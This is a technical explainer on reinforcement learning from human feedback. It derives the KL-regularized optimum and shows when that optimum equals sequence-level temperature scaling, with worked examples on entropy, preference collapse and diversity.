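# The KL-Regularized RLHF Optimum Compared with Temperature Scaling

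## Sampling, temperature and training on a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people rate highly. Temperature is a setting that makes a model's output more or less random without further training. Both change the probability distribution over possible responses. For one particular choice of reward, the ideal result of RLHF is exactly the distribution that a lower temperature would produce. Rewards used in practice differ from that one, so how closely trained models match this result is an open question.

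### The probability of a response

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To generate a response, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way:

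π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and n is the number of tokens in y. The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions.

These products get very small. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. People therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and the log-probability of that response is about −69. At 200 tokens it would be about −139. No probability is above 1, so no term in the sum is above zero, and each added token either lowers the total or leaves it alone. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, point out the consequence: a method that favors high log-probability naturally favors short responses. (Not every short response beats every long one, since the end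 marker has a probability too, and stopping in the middle of a sentence is very unlikely.)

### Two kinds of temperature

Token-level temperature, the setting most people encounter, works on one token at a time. It raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T = 1 changes nothing. A T below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and as T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one.

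Sequence-level temperature scaling does the same thing to whole responses:

π_T(y | x) = π(y | x)^(1/T) / Σ π(y′ | x)^(1/T)

The sum runs over every possible response y′. Token-level and sequence-level temperature are not equivalent, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls the belief that they are a common misconception. Token-level temperature rescales probabilities at each token, by an amount that depends on the tokens so far, while sequence-level temperature rescales them once, over complete responses. As a result, token-level temperature sharpens each choice without regard to what can follow it.

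*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives an example in which a model picks among three actions, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", with probability 0.3 each, and outputs something irrelevant the remaining 0.1 of the time. Setting T to one half squares the probabilities before rescaling. If the irrelevant output counts as a single response, sequence-level scaling gives each action about 0.32 and the irrelevant output about 0.04, which is the desired result. Token-level scaling starts with the first word, where "tap" has probability 0.6 and "close" has 0.3. Squaring and rescaling changes these to 0.78 and 0.20. So "close door" drops from 0.3 to 0.2 only because the other two actions share a first word.

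Exact sampling with a sequence-level temperature is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with a sampler that repeatedly regenerates a response from a random point onward, then keeps or discards the new version by a rule based on the two versions' probabilities. Methods that use less computation face a limit that Tomihari and Sato (2026) work out exactly in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. The difference between token-level and sequence-level temperature scaling at any token depends on how spread out the possible continuations are, which cannot be determined from next-token probabilities alone.

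RLHF also usually scores whole responses, so sequence-level temperature is the right comparison. From here on, "temperature" alone means sequence-level temperature.

### Entropy, KL divergence and diversity

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a given prompt,

H(π) = − Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x)

which is the average of minus log-probability over the model's own responses. A model that chooses evenly among eight responses has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.08 (the unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat). A model that always gives the same response has an entropy of zero.

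Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of how much higher their log-probability is under π than under π_ref. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Dropping responses raises it much less than adding ones that π_ref rarely produces, so π can lose much of its diversity while the divergence stays small. Suppose π_ref chooses evenly among eight responses and π always gives the same one of them. The divergence is only 2.08 nats, even though π has lost seven of the eight responses. If π instead always gave a response that π_ref produces one time in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats.

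Lowering the sequence-level temperature never raises entropy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives a short proof of this. It also shows that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one is the closest to the original in KL divergence, provided that the original has a single most likely response and gives every response some probability.

Lowering the token-level temperature does not always reduce the entropy of the whole sequence. Mattei and Loureiro build a toy model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is nearly equally likely to be 0 or 1, but after a 0 it is almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes the model start with 1 more often, so the second token is more often uncertain. Their numbers give a total entropy of about 1.05 nats at T = 1/2 and 1.07 at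 T = 1/5. The effect is tiny, and they leave open whether it matters in real language models.

Entropy also has a weakness as a measure of diversity, which is that it counts strings of text and ignores what they mean. A model that expresses one idea in a thousand equally likely wordings has an entropy of 6.9 nats. A model that offers four different ideas, each in one fixed wording, has an entropy of 1.4, and most readers would call it the more diverse of the two. If each response expresses exactly one content, the total splits cleanly:

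entropy of responses = entropy of content + average entropy of wording within each content

A measured drop in total entropy could come from either part. The drop is harmless if it only reduces the number of ways the model says "Sure, here's a list", but not if it reduces the range of items that ever appear in the list.

The two parts also interact. For example, a model might express idea A 60% of the time, in six equally likely wordings, and idea B 40% of the time, always in the same words. With T at one half, each wording of A has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.06, while B has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16. Sharpening therefore raises B's share to 73%, because A's probability was split among paraphrases. Karan and Du observe the same effect at single tokens, where sequence-level sharpening favors tokens that lead to a few likely completions over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

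Researchers often measure diversity of wording by counting the distinct word sequences across many samples. For diversity of content, they may use another model to judge whether two samples mean the same thing. On problems with checkable answers, they can also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k is a rough measure of diversity because a model that has lost its alternative approaches to a problem will gain less from extra attempts.

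### The training pipeline

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces the base model. They then train it to do the same kind of prediction on examples of good responses to prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT data for OpenAI's InstructGPT covered about 13,000 prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

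The next ingredient is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Its training data are comparisons. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the developers broke these rankings into pairs. To get from pairs to scores, they needed an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

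P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores mean a 50% chance of preferring either response, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

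The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The size of a fitted gap depends on how often people agree about the pair, so it is large if they nearly always agree and small if they split 55 to 45. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the last stage, the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (PPO, in InstructGPT's case) updates the model toward higher scores. Left alone, this process tends to find responses that fool the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, π_ref, and the objective becomes:

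maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The average E is over responses from the model in training, and the KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves diversity by preventing a collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the score usually arrives at the end of a response while the penalty is spread across its tokens. This doesn't change the sequence-level problem, because the per-token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response.

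This objective has an exact best solution, which reweights the reference model's responses according to their rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that, at the optimum, β · log(π/π_ref) equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Bradley–Terry ignores such constants, so they put this expression in place of the reward:

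P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log [π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

Developers can then fit the language model to the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

Rewards can also come from a program instead of human preferences. For a math problem or a piece of code, the program checks the answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Recent recipes combine these verifiable rewards with the older stages. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one open recipe, Tülu 3, whose developers fine-tuned on about a million examples, then trained on about a million preference pairs, and finished with verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. Many recipes with verifiable rewards also drop the KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the same course, lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to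 K3 as examples from 2026. Dropping the penalty sets β to zero, so the objective no longer ties the model to a reference, and a formula that depends on β no longer describes the target.

### Which model gets sharpened

The reference model is often the fine-tuned model, as it was for InstructGPT, rather than the base model, and sharpening the two can have opposite effects. Suppose a base model answers a question 20% of the time and otherwise continues with more questions, and fine-tuning raises the share of answers to 80%. If we treat each behavior as a single response and set T to one half, sharpening raises the fine-tuned model's share of answers to 94% but lowers the base model's to 6%. A trained model could therefore be an exactly sharpened copy of its reference and still behave very differently from a sharpened copy of its base.

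The literature does not always distinguish pretrained models from instruction-tuned ones. Mittal and colleagues use "base model" for whatever model fine-tuning starts from, and all the base models in their experiments are instruction-tuned releases. In this report, "base model" always means a model straight out of pretraining.

Some evidence suggests that training on a reward mostly sharpens the distribution a model already has. Karan and Du review findings that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning write solutions that were already likely under their base models, and that base models match and then outperform them on pass@k when k is large. Their sampler, which sharpens a base model's distribution without training it, came close to reinforcement learning on several reasoning benchmarks and beat it on some. These results concern verifiable rewards on math, code and science questions,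 and human preferences could behave quite differently. But they make it reasonable to ask whether alignment training is the same as lowering the temperature.

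## The formula for the optimum and the condition under which it is temperature scaling

Training on a reward with a KL penalty has one optimal output distribution for each prompt. A few lines of algebra are enough to derive it and to determine exactly which rewards make it a temperature-scaled version of the reference model's distribution.

### Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt x and a KL coefficient β above zero, and write the training objective as

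J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For now, π can be any distribution over responses, including ones that no particular network could produce. Define a candidate solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling is known as exponential tilting. Z(x), the partition function, does the rescaling. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

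r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Now put this in place of r in the objective. The penalty is β times the average of log(π/π_ref), so the terms in log π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique maximizer, with a score of β log Z(x). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the identity in this form, which also shows that any other distribution scores lower than π* by β times its divergence from π*.

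Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The weights are 0.5 · e² ≈ 3.69, 0.3 · e ≈ 0.82 and 0.2, and their sum Z is about 4.71. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. The objective is log 4.71 ≈ 1.55 for this distribution, compared with 1.30 for the unchanged reference model and 1.31 for always answering A (a reward of 2 minus a divergence of log 2).

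The proof needs Z to be finite. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that Z is always finite if the set of responses is finite or the reward has an upper limit.

Z is impractical to compute for a real language model, but it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt:

log [π*(y₁ | x)/π*(y₂ | x)] = log [π_ref(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β

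A reward gap of 1 therefore multiplies the odds by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.1, and 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01.

These factors explain why researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from one formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL regularization prevents mode collapse (the loss of most of a model's variety), because every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) argues that the objective itself reduces diversity, whichever algorithm optimizes it. The first claim is true but weak, because a response can keep a positive probability and still be too rare for anyone to see.

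### Older versions and the Bayesian reading

The result is much older than RLHF. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace it to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975. Physicists call distributions of this form Boltzmann or Gibbs distributions. Dymetman writes that Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 independently reached related results in control theory, for problems where KL divergence measures the cost of control, and that Ziebart derived the case of a uniform reference in 2010. Dymetman adds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the formula on their own.

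*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a way of updating beliefs. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the paper's example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. exp(r) can be a probability only if rewards are zero or less, but subtracting a constant from all the rewards to meet this condition does not change π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the standard justification for variational inference, a method that approximates a posterior by minimizing a KL divergence.

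Korbak and colleagues also point out that the penalty is needed even with perfect exploration and a reward that perfectly captures human preferences, because without the penalty the best policy would still produce only the highest-reward responses.

### The target and the trained model

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between training that fails because the target π* doesn't describe what people want and training that fails because the model doesn't reach π*. The formula specifies the target, but not whether training reaches it. Fan (2026) notes in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that, in practice, PPO and similar algorithms optimize approximations to the objective and are not guaranteed to reach π*.

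The network may also be unable to represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that in this case, with rewards of 0 or 1 and a small β, training drifts toward models that produce a shrinking set of correct outputs, whereas π* keeps all of them in their original proportions. The prediction is qualitative and does not specify how small β must be.

The β in a paper's settings does not always describe the trained model, because a run that stops early may be far from the optimum for that β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a threshold.

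Some indirect evidence suggests that training moves models roughly toward the optimum. Bai and colleagues found that, during RLHF training, average reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. Korbak and colleagues list this finding as unexplained, but the formula gives the same relationship if rewards are normally distributed under the reference model. If their standard deviation is s, tilting raises the average reward by s²/β and produces a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s times the square root of twice the divergence. However, this calculation compares optima at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues followed models during training, and other paths could produce a similar curve.

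### Log-probability as the reward

Suppose the reward is the reference model's own log-probability, r(x, y) = log π_ref(y | x). Then exp(r/β) is π_ref raised to the power 1/β, and the optimum is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z(x)

This is sequence-level temperature scaling with 1/T = 1 + 1/β, or

T = β/(1 + β)

The temperature is 0.91 at β = 10, 0.5 at β = 1 and 0.09 at β = 0.1, and it is always below 1. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues call such a target the power distribution in *Scalable Power Sampling*. Some training methods, including the sharpening algorithms of Huang and colleagues, use this reward directly.

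In Bayesian terms, the prior is also used as the evidence. At β = 1, the result is proportional to π_ref squared, which is the distribution you would get by drawing two responses independently from the reference model and keeping them only when they were identical. Response quality affects the result only insofar as the reference model already makes good responses more likely.

It also helps to split the penalty into two parts, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* does:

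−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y | x)]

The KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a reward of log π_ref for text likely under the reference model, each with weight β. With no other reward, the optimum is π_ref. Adding log π_ref as a reward raises the weight on log π_ref to β + 1 but leaves the weight on entropy at β. The ratio of the two weights, (β + 1)/β, is the power to which the formula raises π_ref.

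### The exact condition

Other rewards can have the same effect, but only if they are rescaled and shifted versions of log π_ref. For a given prompt, the optimum is a power of π_ref exactly when

r(x, y) = a · log π_ref(y | x) + c(x)

for every response that the reference model can produce. The number a is the typicality weight, c(x) is any constant for that prompt, and the power is the sharpening exponent,

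γ = 1 + a/β

Substituting this reward into the formula for π* gives π_ref to the power γ, since Z absorbs the constant. To prove the converse, suppose that π* equals π_ref^γ / C(x) for some normalizing constant C(x). Setting the logarithm of this equal to the logarithm of the general formula gives

log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x) = γ log π_ref(y | x) − log C(x)

and solving for the reward gives

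r(x, y) = β(γ − 1) · log π_ref(y | x) + β[log Z(x) − log C(x)]

This has the required form, with a = β(γ − 1). Rewards for responses that the reference model never produces do not affect π*, because π* also gives them zero probability.

If we plot each response's reward against its log-probability, all the points must fall on one straight line, with slope a, for the condition to hold. In the example with responses A, B and C, the points are not quite on a line. The slope is about 2.47 between C and B and 1.96 between B and A, so no single temperature turns the original probabilities into the optimal ones.

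Two responses with equal probability must therefore have equal rewards. If a is positive, a more probable response must always have a higher reward, so a reward that ranks even one pair in the opposite order fails the condition. Most rewards worth training on will reverse at least one pair, since training is usually meant to promote some responses over others that are more likely under the model.

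If there are only two possible responses, however, and the reference model gives them different probabilities, every reward meets the condition for some value of a, because a line can always pass through two points. Experiments with yes-or-no questions can still test whether a is the same on every question. It must be the same on all prompts for one temperature to describe the model, though the constant c(x) may vary freely. For instance, if β is 0.1 and a reward has a = 0.1 on factual questions but a = 0 on requests for poems, the optimum has a temperature of 0.5 on the questions and 1 on the poems.

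A negative a raises the temperature. With β = 0.1 and a = −0.05, γ is 0.5 and T is 2. At a = −β the exponent is zero, and all the responses that the reference model can produce become equally likely. Below that point the exponent is negative, and the rarest responses become the most likely. A negative multiple of log π_ref also grows without limit as responses get rarer, so if response length is not capped, Z can be infinite, in which case no optimum exists.

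The condition also depends on the form of the penalty. If KL(π_ref ‖ π) replaced KL(π ‖ π_ref), the optimum would be β · π_ref/(λ − r), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one, and a log-probability reward would no longer produce a power of π_ref.

### Tempering and tilting together

A realistic reward might favor likely text to some extent and favor other things as well. Write it as a · log π_ref plus a residual reward u, which contains everything else. The optimum is then proportional to

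π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(u(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + a/β

Wang and colleagues call this the "tempered and tilted" distribution. It reduces to the temperature change alone when u is the same for every response to a prompt, and to the tilt by u alone when a is zero.

The split is not unique, because any value of a works if u is defined as the remainder. Giving γ a definite value therefore requires a rule for choosing a. A natural rule is to use the slope of a least-squares line fitted to reward against log-probability over the reference model's responses. In the example with A, B and C, the fitted slope is 2.14, so γ is 3.14 and T is about 0.32. Temperature scaling alone at that T would give probabilities of 0.795, 0.160 and 0.045, compared with true values of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. So a reward can fail the exact condition and still produce nearly the same distribution as a temperature change. The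 difference depends on the size of u relative to β, so a small β magnifies deviations from the line.

Papers on this subject use α and β for different quantities. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) bases its method, Soft Preference Learning, on giving the two parts of the penalty separate weights, α for the entropy bonus and β for the preference for likely text. Wang and colleagues use α for the exponent and β for the inverse of the KL coefficient. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses β for the KL coefficient and α for a probability cutoff, which is unrelated to α in the other two papers. The table converts each paper's symbols.

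| Paper | KL coefficient (β here) | Sharpening exponent (γ here) | Typicality weight (a here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | α | β/α | β − α |
| Wang and colleagues | 1/β | α | (α − 1)/β |
| Xiao and colleagues | β | no symbol | no symbol |
| *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* | τ | no symbol | no symbol |

### Rewards learned from preferences

Slocum and colleagues work out what happens when the reward comes from human comparisons of two responses. Suppose that a share p of raters prefers y to y′. Given enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model settles on the gap in scores that reproduces this share:

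r(y) − r(y′) = log [p/(1 − p)]

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

π*(y′) ∝ π_ref(y′) · (1 − p)^(1/β)

DPO has the same optimum, so the result also applies to it. If p equals π_ref(y), the optimum is π_ref to the power 1 + 1/β, which is temperature scaling with a = 1. Otherwise the optimum combines π_ref with the raters' distribution p, and only p is raised to the power 1/β.

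In their example, 80% of raters prefer y and β is 0.1. The raters' odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the trained model gives y 99.9999% of the time. This calculation assumes that the reference model finds the two responses equally likely. Other reference models would give different odds:

| Reference model's probability of y | Odds of y at the optimum | Sharpening exponent γ |
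|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 to 1 | none exists |
| 80% | 4,194,304 to 1 | 11 |
| 20% | 262,144 to 1 | −9 |

All three trained models would almost always answer y, so a user could hardly tell them apart, but only the second is a sharpened version of its reference. The first model's reference is 50/50 and would stay 50/50 at any temperature. The first trained model is instead the raters' distribution at a temperature of 0.1. In the third case, training has reversed the reference model's preference. High concentration alone is therefore not evidence of temperature scaling.

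Values of β this small are normal. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range for RLHF and DPO at 0.01 to 0.1, and use 0.1 in their own experiments. At β = 0.01, the raters' 4-to-1 odds are raised to the hundredth power, which makes them about 10⁶⁰ to 1. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling both leaves the optimum unchanged. The calculation from p therefore applies to a Bradley–Terry reward that hasn't been rescaled.

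It also assumes that the reward model accurately reproduces the raters' split, and that the split is worth preserving. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with the second assumption, because their preference data has a disagreement rate of 37% and much of that is thought to be random error. The formula treats all disagreement the same way, but the effect of amplifying the majority depends on why raters disagree. If two raters differ only because one was careless, it removes noise, as a majority vote would, but if they differ because they hold different political views, it removes one of those views.

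For more than two responses, Slocum and colleagues replace p with the share of people who like a given response best. This assumes the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to many options and cannot represent circular preferences. The optimum is then temperature scaling if and only if these shares are proportional to the reference model's probabilities raised to a power a. With a = 1, people would choose each response as often as the reference model writes it.

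That is conceivable for one-word answers, but not for long ones. The log-probabilities of two ordinary paragraphs can easily differ by 20 nats, in which case a = 1 would require all but about one rater in 500 million to prefer the likelier paragraph. InstructGPT's labelers were nowhere near that unanimous. Xiao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in pairs of responses they generated. The relative probabilities under their reference models, based on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' preference probabilities were much more evenly spread.

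A much smaller typicality weight a is still possible, and it could have a large effect because the exponent depends on a divided by β. With β = 0.1, a weight of only 0.05 gives an exponent of 1.5. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that annotators systematically favor familiar text, which is a reason to expect a positive weight.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the same formula to argue that RLHF can make a model virtually disregard minority preferences, an outcome they call preference collapse. They set β to 1 and assume a reward model that represents the raters perfectly. With two responses, the trained model's odds are then the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, so the trained model matches the raters only if the reference model gives both responses the same probability.

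Suppose the raters prefer y₂ by 80% to 20%, but the reference model's odds are 99 to 1 for y₁. At the optimum, the odds for y₁ are still 99/4, or about 25 to 1, so the trained model produces y₁ 96% of the time. As the reference model's probability of y₁ approaches 100%, so does the trained model's, whatever the raters prefer.

The imbalance here comes from the reference model, whereas in the 80/20 example of Slocum and colleagues it comes from raising the raters' odds to a high power. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 replaces the first problem with the second. y₂ becomes more than 10,000 times as likely as y₁, so the model almost never produces y₁, even though 20% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues give a similar example in their appendix, where β = 0.1 turns a preference of just over 70% into a probability above 99%.

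Preference collapse can occur without sharpening. If the raters split evenly between two responses and β is 1, the optimum is the reference model at a temperature of 1. If the reference model's odds between those responses are 99 to 1, they stay at 99 to 1, and the model has collapsed by the standard of matching the raters.

The argument assumes a Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce reward, a network flexible enough to represent the optimum, and training that finds it. It also assumes that a model's probabilities should match the raters' choices, which is harder to defend for free text than for a multiple-choice poll. Under this objective, they can match exactly only if the reference model is uniform over all valid responses. Xiao and colleagues accept that no language model is uniform in this way, and a model's unequal probabilities also keep its text fluent.

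Their evidence that collapse happens in practice is that the reference models' relative probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, since longer responses are usually less probable. If so, the clustering is weak evidence about opinions. A short answer can be billions of times more likely than a long one that expresses the same view. The probability of a view is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of wording it, and comparing two individual responses does not measure that sum.

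Changing the divergence would not remove the effect. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference model's probabilities still multiply the result under any f-divergence, a broad family of measures that includes KL. In their view, stopping training early reduces the bias somewhat but does not change the target.

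## What the formula predicts for diversity

The optimal model can lose diversity in two ways. The reward may favor responses that are already likely under the reference model, or the tilt may be so strong that a few high-scoring responses get most of the probability. We can calculate the two effects separately, and they depend on β differently.

### Splitting a reward into two parts

Write a reward as r = a · log π_ref + u + constant, as in the last section, and take the typicality weight a from the least-squares line over the reference model's responses. The slope of that line is

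a = Cov(r, log π_ref) / Var(log π_ref)

With this choice, the residual reward u averages zero and has no correlation with log π_ref. The split works for any reward, provided that log π_ref varies. (If the reference model finds all responses equally likely, there is no slope to fit, and changing the temperature does nothing.)

The usual measure of how well a line fits is R², the share of the reward's variance that the line accounts for:

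R² = a² · Var(log π_ref) / Var(r)

An R² of 1 means every response lies on the line, which is the exact condition for temperature scaling. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, R² is 0.996, which is why a single temperature came close to the true optimum.

However, R² does not depend on β. Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 2, R² is 0.99 and β is 0.1. The residual then has a standard deviation of 0.2, which becomes 2 after dividing by β. A response one standard deviation above the line gains a factor of e², or about 7, over a response on the line. The optimum would therefore differ noticeably from a temperature change, even though the fit is nearly perfect.

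A reward that is uncorrelated with log π_ref can also have a large effect. An R² of zero means that the change does not resemble a temperature change, but it does not limit the size of the change. Suppose the reference model gives one response 98% of the time and two others 1% each, and their rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The slope and R² are both exactly zero. The reference model's entropy is 0.11 nats, and at β = 1 the optimum's entropy is 0.15. At β = 0.22 the first two responses are about equally likely, and the entropy is 0.69. By β = 0.1 the second response has 99.6% of the probability, and the entropy has fallen to 0.03.

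### How entropy responds to the tilt

Rearranging the last section's split of the KL penalty gives an identity for entropy:

H(π) = E[−log π_ref(y | x)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term measures how unlikely π's responses are under the reference model, on average. The identity holds for any π, including a trained model that never reached its optimum. So a model loses entropy by shifting toward text that is more likely under the reference model, by diverging from the reference model, or both.

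To see how the optimum changes with β, it is easier to work with λ = 1/β, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* does. λ = 0 is the reference model, and a larger λ means a stronger tilt. A small increase in λ multiplies each response's weight by slightly more if its reward is higher. As a result, the average of any quantity f changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward:

dE[f]/dλ = Cov(f, r)

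With f = r, the average reward rises at the rate Var(r). With f = log π_ref, the average log-probability under the reference model changes at the rate Cov(r, log π_ref). The KL divergence of the optimum is λ · E[r] − log Z, and log Z grows at the rate E[r], so the divergence grows at the rate λ · Var(r). Putting these into the identity gives

dH/dλ = −Cov(r, log π_ref) − λ · Var(r)

with the covariance and variance both taken under the tilted distribution at the current λ. Since log π* is log π_ref + λr minus a constant, this is the same as −Cov(r, log π*). The entropy of the optimum falls whenever the reward correlates positively with the optimum's own log-probabilities. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) credits Liu and Cui and colleagues with a similar covariance formula for single training steps, though it found only weak correlations with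 the entropy changes in actual runs.

In the simplest case, only one option is rewarded. If that option has probability p, the entropy H at first changes at the rate −p(H + log p), so it falls if p is above e^(−H) and rises if p is below it. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) derives this threshold for a small change to the score of a single token. When the entropy is 1.28 nats, the threshold is 0.28, so a small reward narrows the distribution if the option has a 40% chance and widens it if the option has a 10% chance.

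At λ = 0 the variance term vanishes, and the covariance is a · Var(log π_ref). To first order, a weak tilt therefore lowers entropy if a is positive and raises it if a is negative. The residual u affects entropy only at second order, in proportion to λ². It usually lowers entropy, but it can raise it if the rewards vary mostly among rare responses, as in the 98% example.

We can compare the sizes of the two effects if we assume that reward and log-probability are jointly normal under the reference model. The loss of entropy is then

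H(π_ref) − H(π*) = (a/β) · V + [a² · V + Var(u)] / (2β²)

where V is Var(log π_ref). As an illustration, suppose that log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the residual has a standard deviation of 1, and a is 0.02. R² is then only about 4%. At β = 1 the optimum loses 2.5 nats, of which 2 come from the first term. At β = 0.1 it loses 72 nats, of which 20 come from the first term and 50 from the residual. So a weak preference for likely text can dominate the loss under a strong penalty and account for a minority of it under a weak one. (The normal approximation must fail before the entropy reaches zero, so it applies only to responses long enough to have that much entropy to lose.)

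For any value of a, as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the responses with the highest reward and divides the probability among them in the reference model's proportions. A reward model outputs a real number with many digits, so exact ties are rare and the limit is usually a single response, even when a is strongly negative.

### An example with four answers

Suppose a reference model gives four answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows the optimum for three rewards. The entropy in each row is the average of −log π_ref minus the KL divergence, as in the identity above.

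| Reward | β | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average −log π_ref | KL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| log π_ref | 1 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 1.14 | 0.06 | 1.08 |
| −log π_ref | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| 1 for the second and fourth answers, 0 for the others | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.48 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

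The first reward is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 0.5. About two thirds of the lost entropy comes from the shift toward more likely answers, and the rest comes from the KL divergence.

The second reward has a = −1, so at β = 1 the sharpening exponent γ is zero and the answers become equally likely. Lowering β to 0.5 tilts the distribution past uniform, to probabilities of 0.12, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.48, and the entropy falls back to 1.24.

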